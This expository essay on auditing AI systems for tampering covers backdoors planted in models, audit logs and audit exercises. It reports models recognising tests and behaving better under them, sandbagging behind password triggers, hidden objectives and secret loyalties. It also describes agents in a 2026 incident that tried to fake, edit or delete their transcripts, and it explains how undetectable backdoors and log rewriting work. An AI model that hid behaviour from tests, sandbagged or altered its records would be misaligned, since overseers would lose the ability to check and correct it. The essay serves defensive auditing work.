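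*WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) reports that, on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued its violation notice in September 2015, sixteen months after the date on the study. By then, Volkswagen had admitted to installing the software in nearly half a million cars, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015).

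The road tests worked because the software could not tell them from ordinary driving, which was when the cars misbehaved. Almost any long trip with the right instruments would have exposed the problem. A backdoored model is harder to catch this way because it behaves well in ordinary use as well as in tests. Realistic tests prevent a model from detecting that it is being tested, but they don't make a rare trigger more likely to appear.

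### Language models can recognise tests too

AI developers and outside evaluators have reported that language models sometimes recognise evaluations. Some models have written in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial or is probably a test. In some experiments, models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, and some behaved better when they seemed to think they were being tested. Models can learn to recognise tests without anyone planting the ability, because their training text contains plenty of writing about how people test AI. An attacker could exploit this ability by training a model to misbehave only when nothing suggests a test.

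A clean sample is less informative when the model recognises tests. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the hospital's 300 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30 tests are evidence of how it behaves in use, so the limit on p rises from about 1% to about 10%. If the model recognises every test, the clean results show only how it behaves in tests. The hospital can't easily find out how many tests the model recognises, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

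Replaying real requests is the nearest equivalent to driving on real roads. The hospital could remove the patients' names from questions in its own logs, then send those questions to the model in the usual format at the usual times.

### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

Cryptographers have shown that better tests can't solve the whole problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by altering a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the amount, so that it can sell this as a service. It can do so with a digital signature:

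1. The company creates a secret key and a matching public key.
2. It adds a small component to the model, which treats certain digits of each application as a signature on the rest and checks them with the public key.
3. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every honest application, the model answers normally.
4. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the answer.

The bank doesn't have the secret key, so it could test the model for centuries without activating the backdoor, however it chose its tests. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such a backdoor can be planted in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), provided one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most modern cryptography would fail if they didn't.

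This result is about black-box access. Somebody who has the weights still can't find an input that activates the backdoor, but they might notice the component that checks signatures, because the proof doesn't guarantee that it is hidden. Further training won't necessarily remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network with one extra layer so that the standard training method leaves its weights exactly as they were.

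Hiding a backdoor from someone with white-box access is harder, and the 2022 proof covers only two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. An honest trainer draws that layer's weights at random and then trains only the output layer. A dishonest trainer uses the same method and data but tampers with the random numbers. In one construction, the numbers look like draws from a bell curve, except that they bunch into thin, evenly spaced bands along one secret direction. Anyone who knows the direction can reverse the model's answer to any input by making the same small change to it. Finding the direction without being told would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers consider hard enough to base new encryption on. The other construction relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the task of finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

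The white-box backdoor uses the same secret change for every input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and use the backdoor themselves. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for the lattice version, an outsider can efficiently find changes that fool the model even more effectively than the secret one. The backdoor therefore gives its owner no real advantage, even though it is undetectable.

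Bogdanov and colleagues describe a stronger backdoor for networks with many layers. It lets the trainer take any input and find a quite different one that the model treats as almost the same, which outsiders can't do. The tampered and honest models have nearly the same statistical distribution, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess which was which. But the first layer must have random weights that training never changes, and the later layers must meet strict limits on how much they stretch or shrink differences between inputs. Ordinary language models aren't built like this. Other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider those constructions far from practical.

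### No detector works against every attack

A detector might also fail because the attacker designed the attack around it. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) asked whether one detector could work against every possible way of poisoning the training data. They gave the detector all the training data and the exact distribution of clean data, which makes the task easier than it is in practice. Even so, they found that if the number of possible training examples is infinite, every detector has some attack that it detects no better than chance.

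For a finite number of possible examples K, a detector needs a large training set before universal detection becomes possible. If it may be wrong 10% of the time, and if clean and poisoned data may overlap slightly, the training set must contain at least about

√(0.0016 × K)

examples. For a well-known table of flower measurements, that is about 60. For small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, it is about 10⁹⁴², far more than the number of atoms in the universe.

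To see where the square root comes from, suppose the attacker secretly picks a thousandth of all possible clean pictures and draws the poison only from those. Each poisoned picture looks clean on its own. Only repeats could reveal the smaller pool, and with so many possible pictures there would be almost none.

The standard for a detector here is demanding, because most of the attacks the theorem covers would be useless to a real attacker. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detectors can work in specific situations, but they conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the attack or the data.

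### Checking one input at a time

A defender may do better by asking whether a particular input is activating a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original model that answers yes or no, and the kind of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker makes an altered model that gives a different answer to the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a tiny fraction ε of inputs.
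4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The choice in step 2 must be random, because if the attacker could choose the trigger, they could make the two cases look exactly alike.

The defender can collect the model's answers to random inputs, train a new predictor on them, and use it to predict the answer to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if the model's actual answer differs from the majority prediction. A rare trigger defeats random testing, but it helps the defender here because the samples will probably contain no altered answers.

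With unlimited computing power, the defence works if ε is much smaller than 1/V, where V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which models of that type can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, V is 1 for rules that approve every applicant with an income above some cut-off. Depending on the cut-off, such a rule can approve or refuse any one applicant, but no cut-off approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. Large neural networks are far more flexible, so their V is large.

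Real defenders also have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues proved that they can still defend any type of model that is efficient to learn from examples. For small decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, the check takes no longer than running the tree once. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small programs, because an attacker can scramble a program so that defenders can't identify the altered part. It is an open question whether the networks produced by ordinary training are more like the trees or the scrambled programs.

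### Would a real attacker use one?

The proofs show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but they don't show that anyone has planted one. Attackers may not need them while simpler backdoors get past ordinary tests. But the makers of the Flame malware used an unpublished cryptographic attack when they needed one, so a state might well use an undetectable backdoor in a model if it needed to.

As Khilar points out, the white-box theorems assume that the attacker constructs the weights. A dishonest supplier or a senior engineer might be able to do that, but an outsider who plants documents on the web can't.

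In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that such an outsider can't protect a backdoor cryptographically. Suppose a secret rule decides which inputs activate the backdoor, and the rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can use the same training to learn it. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it.

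Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker could install the rule and the defender could recover it when the secret was a single position in the input, but both did no better than chance when the secret made the rule a hard cryptographic problem.

This is of limited help because the defender needs examples known to activate the backdoor. An investigator might have them after an incident, but a hospital checking a new model would not. The argument also applies to reconstructing a backdoor's rule, not to detecting that a backdoor exists.

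### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an owner can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to people washing their hands without first checking them for germs. Their method builds on an older technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. A user who wants 7 + 5 picks a random number, say 20, and asks for 7 + 20, which is 27. The user then asks for 5 − 20, which wraps round to 85, and finally for 27 + 85, which gives 12. All three answers will be right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with many different random numbers, the most common result will almost certainly be correct, even though the user never finds out which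 inputs the program gets wrong.

The technique works because the answer to one sum can be calculated from the answers to other, random sums. Goldwasser, Shafer and their colleagues proved similar results for models whose task is close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to a shallow decision tree. They make assumptions about the task but none about the model, so the owner doesn't have to trust the supplier. But nobody knows how to turn a doctor's question about a patient into random questions whose answers can be combined to answer the original, so the method can't yet clean a medical assistant.

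Another defence is to add random noise to an input several times and average the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that this neutralises a backdoor if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a bigger change.

### Control over training

A customer who controls the training has more options than one who receives a finished model. The bank could specify the data and the method, and demand a cryptographic proof that the company followed them. It would also have to supply the random numbers or generate them jointly with the company, because tampering with those numbers is enough to plant the white-box backdoors of 2022. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The approach suits a bank that knows how to train a model and only needs to rent computers, but most customers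 hire a company because they don't know how to train one.

A hospital that downloads a finished model has none of these options, but the model's developer does, and could stop any one engineer from choosing the random numbers.

### What a clean result licenses

If the model passes 300 tests on questions from the hospital's own records, it probably gives unacceptable answers to fewer than 1% of such questions, unless it detected the tests and changed its answers. This is good evidence against crude sabotage and common faults. The result applies only to the version tested, with the same system prompt and settings, so the hospital should record the hashes of everything it tested and test again after an update.

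A clean result is weaker evidence against a hidden backdoor. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 2% chance that its supplier's model contains one, and expects its scanner to find half of the backdoors a supplier might plant. A clean scan then lowers the chance to about 1%. Running the same scanner again would hardly lower it further, because the scanner would probably miss the same backdoors. Black-box testing doesn't lower the chance of a signature-based backdoor at all, so the hospital has to judge that risk by who trained the model and who could have altered it since.

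## Can the audit trail itself be trusted?

A hospital can check that nobody has altered its audit trail if someone outside the attacker's reach keeps a recent hash of it. But the hash can't show whether the logging software recorded events completely and accurately. To check that, the hospital needs a second record from an independent source. Both checks matter because anyone who tampers with a model has good reason to alter the log too.

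### A chain of hashes

To make a log tamper-evident, the logging software puts a hash of the previous entry into each new one. Here are three entries from the hospital's log, with invented three-character hashes.

| Entry | Event | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00: The release account loads version 4 of the model | None | 7c1 |
| 2 | 09:20: Lee, an administrator, changes the system prompt | 7c1 | e05 |
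| 3 | 09:45: The assistant recommends a dose | e05 | 3b8 |

The software computes each hash from the whole entry, including the previous hash stored in it. Suppose Lee edits entry 2 to say that he only read the system prompt. The edited entry has a different hash, say 91d, but entry 3 still contains e05. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 would cause a mismatch too. But Lee could edit entry 3 without causing a mismatch, because no later entry contains its hash yet.

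If Lee controls the whole log, he can also repair the chain. He replaces e05 in entry 3 with 91d, which changes the hash of entry 3 from 3b8 to, say, f42. He then has to update every later entry, but a short program could soon do that even for a million entries. The repaired chain is consistent and contains no sign of an earlier version.

A checkpoint held by another party exposes this. Suppose the software sent 3b8 to the hospital's outside auditors at 10:00. When they later recompute the chain up to entry 3, they get f42 instead, so they know somebody has rewritten the chain. The checkpoint doesn't show what entry 2 originally contained, so the hospital also needs a copy of the log that Lee can't reach. Lee can still rewrite anything the software has logged since the last checkpoint.

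Designers of logs for AI agents accept this limit. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that approves or blocks an agent's tool calls and chains its decisions together. He concedes that only an external checkpoint will reveal that someone with enough access has rewritten the whole log. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, send their checkpoints to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. They recommend this mainly for organisations that may end up in a dispute and haven't agreed whom to trust. They think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits.

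### When an intruder takes over the logging machine

The software can also use a secret key to compute a code for each entry, so that someone without the key can't repair the chain after altering it. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 trials of such a log with five kinds of alteration, including deleted and reordered entries. The check caught every alteration, but the simulated attacker didn't have the key. A real intruder who takes over the logging machine may find the key there, because the software needs it to write new entries.

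In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a way to limit the damage:

1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a starting key, A₁.
2. The logging machine writes entry 1 and uses A₁ to compute a code that authenticates the hash chain so far.
3. It hashes A₁ to get the next key, A₂, and permanently erases A₁.
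4. It uses A₂ for entry 2, and so on.

If an intruder breaks in after entry 500, the only key on the machine is A₅₀₁. A hash can't be reversed, so the intruder can't work out A₅₀₀ or any earlier key, and can't forge the first 500 entries. The trusted machine still has A₁ and can compute every key from it to check the log. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier entries forward security. Bellare and Yee later formally defined it in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2003) and built versions they could prove secure, including one for access logs.

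Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that an intruder who breaks into the logging machine controls what it records from then on. The intruder can also delete old entries, and the trusted machine can detect this only when the logging machine next contacts it. If the two machines have a fast, reliable connection, it is simpler to send each entry to the trusted machine as soon as it is created. Cliff Stoll, an astronomer who tracked a computer intruder in the 1980s, did something similar by attaching a printer to a networked computer, which produced a paper record that an intruder couldn't delete over the network.

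### Merkle trees and public logs

With a chain, an auditor who wants to check one old entry against the latest checkpoint has to recompute everything since. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The log's keeper hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄, where H is the hash function:

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

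To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the keeper supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The auditor hashes entry 3, combines that hash with the two supplied values, and checks that the result matches the root. For a log with about a million entries, the proof needs only 20 such values.

Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees to keep public logs of website certificates. The internet standards body IETF describes the system in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021). Anyone can read the logs, so a company can discover that an authority has issued a certificate for its website to a stranger. A log's keeper can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, using what IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025) calls a consistency proof.

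A log's dishonest operator might keep two versions of it and show them to different people. The versions would have different root hashes, so readers could detect the deception by comparing hashes. An AI company could try the same thing with a customer and a regulator, but a single public checkpoint would make that hard.

Major browsers reject website certificates unless a log operator has promised to record them, so a forger gains little by keeping a certificate out of the logs. Logs of AI systems rarely have this advantage, because an email, for example, can be delivered whether or not it is logged.

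### Events that nobody recorded

No hash chain, signature or Merkle tree can reveal an event that the logging software never recorded. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the other, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule based only on the log must give the same result for both and can't safely conclude that a person approved every email. Checkpoints don't help, because the third email was never in the chain.

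Zhao cites *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on agent harnesses, the programs that pass messages between a language model and its tools and usually write the log too. Dai, Yang and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of a coding harness called aider, then made aider write false records in 28 runs. The chain passed verification in all 28, although aider had left out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in the other 14.

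Dai and colleagues had also kept a ledger outside the harness. One part copied every request to the model and every reply, and another listed the processes that started and the files that changed. They exposed all 28 by comparing this ledger with the harness's log, treating anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the log as a fabrication.

The chain was bound to miss all 28, because the harness hashed false entries exactly as it would have hashed true ones. The ledger's perfect score is also weak evidence, since the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a later, more informative test, they fixed the comparison rules in advance, ran three harnesses 84 times with a different company's model, and altered copies of the logs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and found no fabrications in the 84 unaltered logs. On an earlier set, it had caught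 109 of 115 alterations, but it had also flagged 37 of 115 clean logs until the researchers exempted more kinds of harmless text.

Careful reading was an unreliable way to find altered logs. One language model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean logs. A majority vote of three human volunteers detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

The ledger also exposed accidental gaps in the logs. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected them and logged neither the model's reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs looked complete but were missing tool calls for this or a similar reason.

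The outside ledger is not fully reliable either. When the researchers made a harness report a failed software test as passed, both to the model and in its log, the copied messages contained the same false result. The list of processes exposed the falsehood because it showed that the test had ended with an error. Whoever runs the ledger could also rewrite it. For one set of runs, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, and these matched the ledger exactly. A hospital might ask its provider for similar copies.

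### One claim and three logs

Zhao works through an example, with invented records and no agent actually run, of how an auditor could use several logs together. In the example, a firm has an agent that emails documents, and the firm claims that a person approves every external email. An auditor can't check this claim until the firm specifies which emails it covers, what counts as approval, which records would settle the question and who writes them.

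Zhao therefore narrows the claim to external emails with attachments that the agent sent in March 2026. A signed-in person must have approved each email's recipient and exact attachment beforehand. The agent, the server that issues approvals and the mail gateway each write their own log, and every external email has to pass through the gateway.

| Email | What the logs show | Finding |
|---|---|---|
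| tx-19 | The server logged a person's approval four seconds before delivery, and the recipient and attachment match in all three logs | Met the policy |
| tx-23 | The gateway delivered it. The agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, has no approval | Violated the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no approval, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage | Undecidable |
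| A fourth email | The gateway shows it leaving the agent's account, but neither of the other logs mentions it | Undecidable, because a person may have used the same account |

The auditor then gives the whole claim one of three verdicts. It is *contradicted* if the records establish even one violation, so tx-23 alone contradicts the March claim. It is *supported* only if an independent record shows that the logs cover every email and each email met the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor says which record is missing. Without tx-23, the March claim would be undecidable. The agent's log was signed and chained and passed verification, but it was missing the fourth email.

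The chat confirmation for tx-23 doesn't count as approval because the agent's own interface recorded it, and a tampered agent could have invented it. Zhao's proofs assume that an agent may leave out actions but never records ones it didn't take. Dai and colleagues' false sentences show that this assumption may not hold, so an auditor who suspects tampering should also check the entries in the agent's log against another source.

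The hospital could treat tampering in the same way. It could claim that two people approved every system prompt the assistant used in March, because the claim that nobody tampered with the assistant is too vague to check. A separate program between the assistant and the model could hash the system prompt in every request, and the auditor could compare those hashes with the hashes of the approved versions. Any hash without a match would contradict the claim. This wouldn't catch an intruder who changed the prompt later, in the model server's memory.

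### What an AI log has to record

A log that holds only questions and answers will rarely reveal tampering, because it doesn't show what produced the answers. Bindschaedler and colleagues list eight kinds of information for each action by an agent, including what the model proposed, who approved it, what the software actually did and which code was running. For tampering, the most useful entries are these:

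| What to record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the model, adapters and serving code behind each answer | The server used an unapproved version for an afternoon |
| Versions of the system prompt and tool definitions | Someone edited the instructions and later restored them |
| Every configuration change, with the names of whoever made and approved it | An administrator switched off a filter without permission |
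| The details of each tool call, both as the model proposed it and as the software ran it | Something between the model and the tool changed the dose or the recipient |
| Hashes of the documents and memories that the model read | Someone planted a false medical record |

Logs can easily leave out the details of tool calls. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard for agents requires logs to name the requested action but does not require details such as the recipient. A log could then show that an assistant sent an email but not that it went to a thief. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the model's written reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to store it.

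Most current tools for recording what AI agents do fall well short of providing a trustworthy audit trail. In June 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven agent-tracing tools and found none that made its stored records tamper-evident. His own system recorded every expected model call and tool call in ten test scenarios, but only about 65% of all the kinds of evidence the scenarios required. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

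### Privacy, storage and retention

A log detailed enough to expose tampering may also contain patients' names and illnesses. One solution is to put only hashes in the chain and store the encrypted text elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can get the keys to only those three. Hashes alone don't guarantee privacy. If an entry contains only a common drug and dose, someone could hash every likely combination until one matches.

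Patients may also ask the hospital to erase their data, but deleting an entry would break the chain. Kodathala's system erases the encrypted text and leaves the rest of the entry in place, so the chain still verifies. Investigators can then see that the assistant did something at 09:45, but not what it did.

The data that makes a log tamper-evident takes up little space. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system adds 512 bytes per event. At 10 million requests a day and one event per request, that is about 5 gigabytes a day. Their blockchain checkpoints cost about a quarter of a cent each, so one per minute would cost a little over $3 a day. The logged text needs far more space, especially if the operator keeps two records of it. Dai and colleagues stored a ledger 2.78 times the size of the logs it checked, though they estimate that 1.08 times would be enough.

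Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, suggests sending a checkpoint immediately for important events, such as approvals and changes to access rights, and batching routine messages. The hospital could similarly keep some records longer than others. Records of model versions and configuration changes are small and contain almost nothing about patients, so it could keep them for many years in case tampering is discovered late, and erase conversations much sooner.

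### The EU's logging duty

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. An amendment in July 2026 postponed this requirement. According to Zhao, it now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

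Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company might therefore satisfy it with a log that only the agent's own software writes. Standards bodies were still working on more detailed logging rules in September 2026, and these could close the gap.

### Records of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report and press coverage date the attack to 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI had records of what its agents had been doing, but it found only on 20 July that they had probably been responsible, at least four days after Hugging Face knew of the attack.

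Those records were much more useful afterwards, when investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, used them to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. They found that about 700 of the agents had taken part in the attack. Brömme reports that they also found attempts to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts, and a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls. He argues that evidence about agents shouldn't depend only on records the agents can reach. Outside checkpoints would have made it harder to rewrite the transcripts later, but only for messages the logging software had captured before an agent altered them.

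## What can an audit of a complex AI system establish?

An audit can establish that one version of a system passed certain checks on a certain date, as far as the auditors could see. This is good evidence against carelessness, and a hospital choosing a supplier should want it. It is weaker evidence against tampering, because people who tamper with a system try to hide it, and most auditors see little of the system.

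### How much auditors get to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares what auditors can do with four kinds of access: black-box, white-box, grey-box (access to some of a model's internals), and "outside-the-box" (access to information about how the developer built and runs the model).

| Access | What auditors get | How it could help them find tampering |
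|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to their own questions | They can compare the answers with an earlier version's, or try a suspected trigger |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as log probabilities | They can detect smaller changes |
| White-box | Weights and activations, and the ability to train the model further | They can hash the weights and run backdoor scanners |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | They can look for poisoned data or a change that nobody approved |

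Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with only black-box access are likely to miss backdoors, because they have to guess which questions to ask. A developer who learns the questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors who have the weights can also use searches such as trigger inversion.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it lets auditors test the behaviour that users will get. Such testing can therefore expose tampering outside the weights, such as an edited system prompt.

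*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that at the start of 2026 most auditors could only query models as ordinary users do. They rarely had more than a few weeks for an audit, and often had only days. Developers hardly ever showed them training data, model internals or even basic documents about training. Government institutes in the US and UK had somewhat better access, as did the non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research.

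Developers worry that auditors might leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their programs remotely on the developer's servers, so that the weights never leave, or work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried protected hardware for this purpose, but only on small systems that were not in production. The technical obstacles look manageable, but Casper and colleagues expect developers to keep limiting access unless the law requires more.

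Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditors have to take on trust.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Main access | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box queries and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, or long-running concealment |
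| 3 | Years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026 they thought auditors could already manage level 1 and would be able to manage level 2 by about the middle of the year. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. The costs are loose estimates.

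The last column mostly concerns a company that deceives its auditors. An intruder or a dishonest engineer also deceives the company, so its managers would want the auditors to succeed and could show them whatever they asked for. A level 2 audit might find more than the table suggests. It would probably find less if the managers had ordered the change.

### Which system did the auditors examine?

Even a correct finding may be about the wrong system. A developer usually runs many versions of its models, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product and versions customized for particular customers. Auditors who examine only the best-known version learn little about the others. Brundage and colleagues also report that providers have updated models in the middle of an evaluation, and have switched to weaker or quantized versions when their servers were overloaded, without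 telling the evaluators.

Hashes and attestation can close much of this gap by showing that the live server has loaded the files the auditors examined. If a provider doesn't offer attestation, the auditors can compare the endpoint's answers with those of the version they tested. Level 2 includes this kind of check, but level 1 does not.

Brundage and colleagues say that audit findings can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the filters, tools and system prompts around the model. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

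An update need not invalidate the whole audit. If the hospital edits its system prompt, an earlier review of the model's training data still holds, but earlier tests of the assistant's answers become less reliable. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing things that change slowly, such as who may approve a release, every six or twelve months. Each new release or training run would trigger its own review, and software would monitor the settings continuously.

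### Could skilled auditors find a planted behaviour?

Researchers have tested audits by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the software that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without data access failed.

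Three successes out of four is encouraging, but the result comes from a single model, and outside auditors rarely get the training data that those successes depended on. Reading the data would also have helped less if the relevant examples had looked harmless, as they did in Phantom Transfer.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Another team of three or four people had 160 working hours between them to identify those two, and could question the models and study their activations.

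The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. Guessing would have done better on average. The first team had misled them by training harmless quirks into the models, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives. Real models also have harmless quirks, but nobody chose them to confuse auditors.

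In a second round, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models further. They got two of the five right. A single worked example of a test question restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the honest ones too, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The example also had to come from the affected test, because examples from other tests did not work. An auditor looking for tampering may not know which task to try.

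In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the exercise many times. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half on documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

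The agent questioned each model and finished with ten guesses, any one of which could count as a success. It ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools:

- With ordinary questions alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.
- The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It gave the model many varied openings of plain text, outside the usual chat format, and let the model continue them.
- Averaged over all the tools, the rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing.
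- It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. No tool improved on ordinary questions by more than 2.1 percentage points there.

Tools that used the models' internals did worse than the best black-box tools. One of them, which pushed the models' activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3% because the models then reported faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

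These results complicate the case for deeper access, because auditors also need tools that make good use of it. They don't refute it, because none of the tools gave the agent the training data or the original model for comparison. The agent also ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might do better.

*AuditBench* gives no false alarm rate, because every model in it had a hidden behaviour. The exercise at the UK institute suggests that false alarms could be a serious problem.

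*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) studied models that secretly favoured a particular party in narrow circumstances, which is closer to the tampering that Banerjee and Aarne worry about. Black-box audits missed this loyalty unless the auditors already knew whom the model served, and even then the detection rate rose only modestly.

Auditors may do no better with a record of work than with a model. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors read the complete record of a research project without knowing whether the researcher had sabotaged it, and they struggled to catch sabotage.

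An audit's result can depend as much on how the auditors set up their tools as on the model they examine. Petri, a widely used auditing tool, has one AI model invent a scenario, a second respond to it and a third score the response from 1 to 10. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to measure how often coding models cheated on impossible tasks. When they gave the auditing model records of earlier tests, the average score for one pair of models rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the effect came from a short summary of what those tests were about. When they instead gave it a real codebase to make the scenario more realistic, another pair's score fell from 4.8 to 1.3. Two competent auditors could therefore use the same tool on the same model and disagree about whether it cheats.

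### How much are planted behaviours like real tampering?

Most of these researchers care mainly about bad behaviour that arises by accident in training, and they worry that planted behaviour is unrealistically easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow extra training tends to leave clear traces inside a model. This is less of a drawback for studying tampering, because an attacker also plants the behaviour on purpose. Taylor and colleagues say their set-up represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators.

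The exercises still differ from real tampering in ways that favour the auditors. The AI agent in *AuditBench* knew there was something to find. Several of the behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary conversation, whereas an attacker could hide a backdoor behind a rare trigger. An attacker can also test a backdoor against published auditing tools and revise it until the tools miss it. The exercises therefore probably overstate the chance of finding a well-made backdoor, though they may understate the chance of finding a clumsy one if the auditors have plenty of time and a cooperative developer.

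### Too much to examine

Each model in *AuditBench* has 70 billion weights. Reading one model's weights at one per second would take more than 2,000 years, so auditors depend on software to summarise them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the raw output of such software was too long and noisy for their agent to use, so they had to filter it in several stages.

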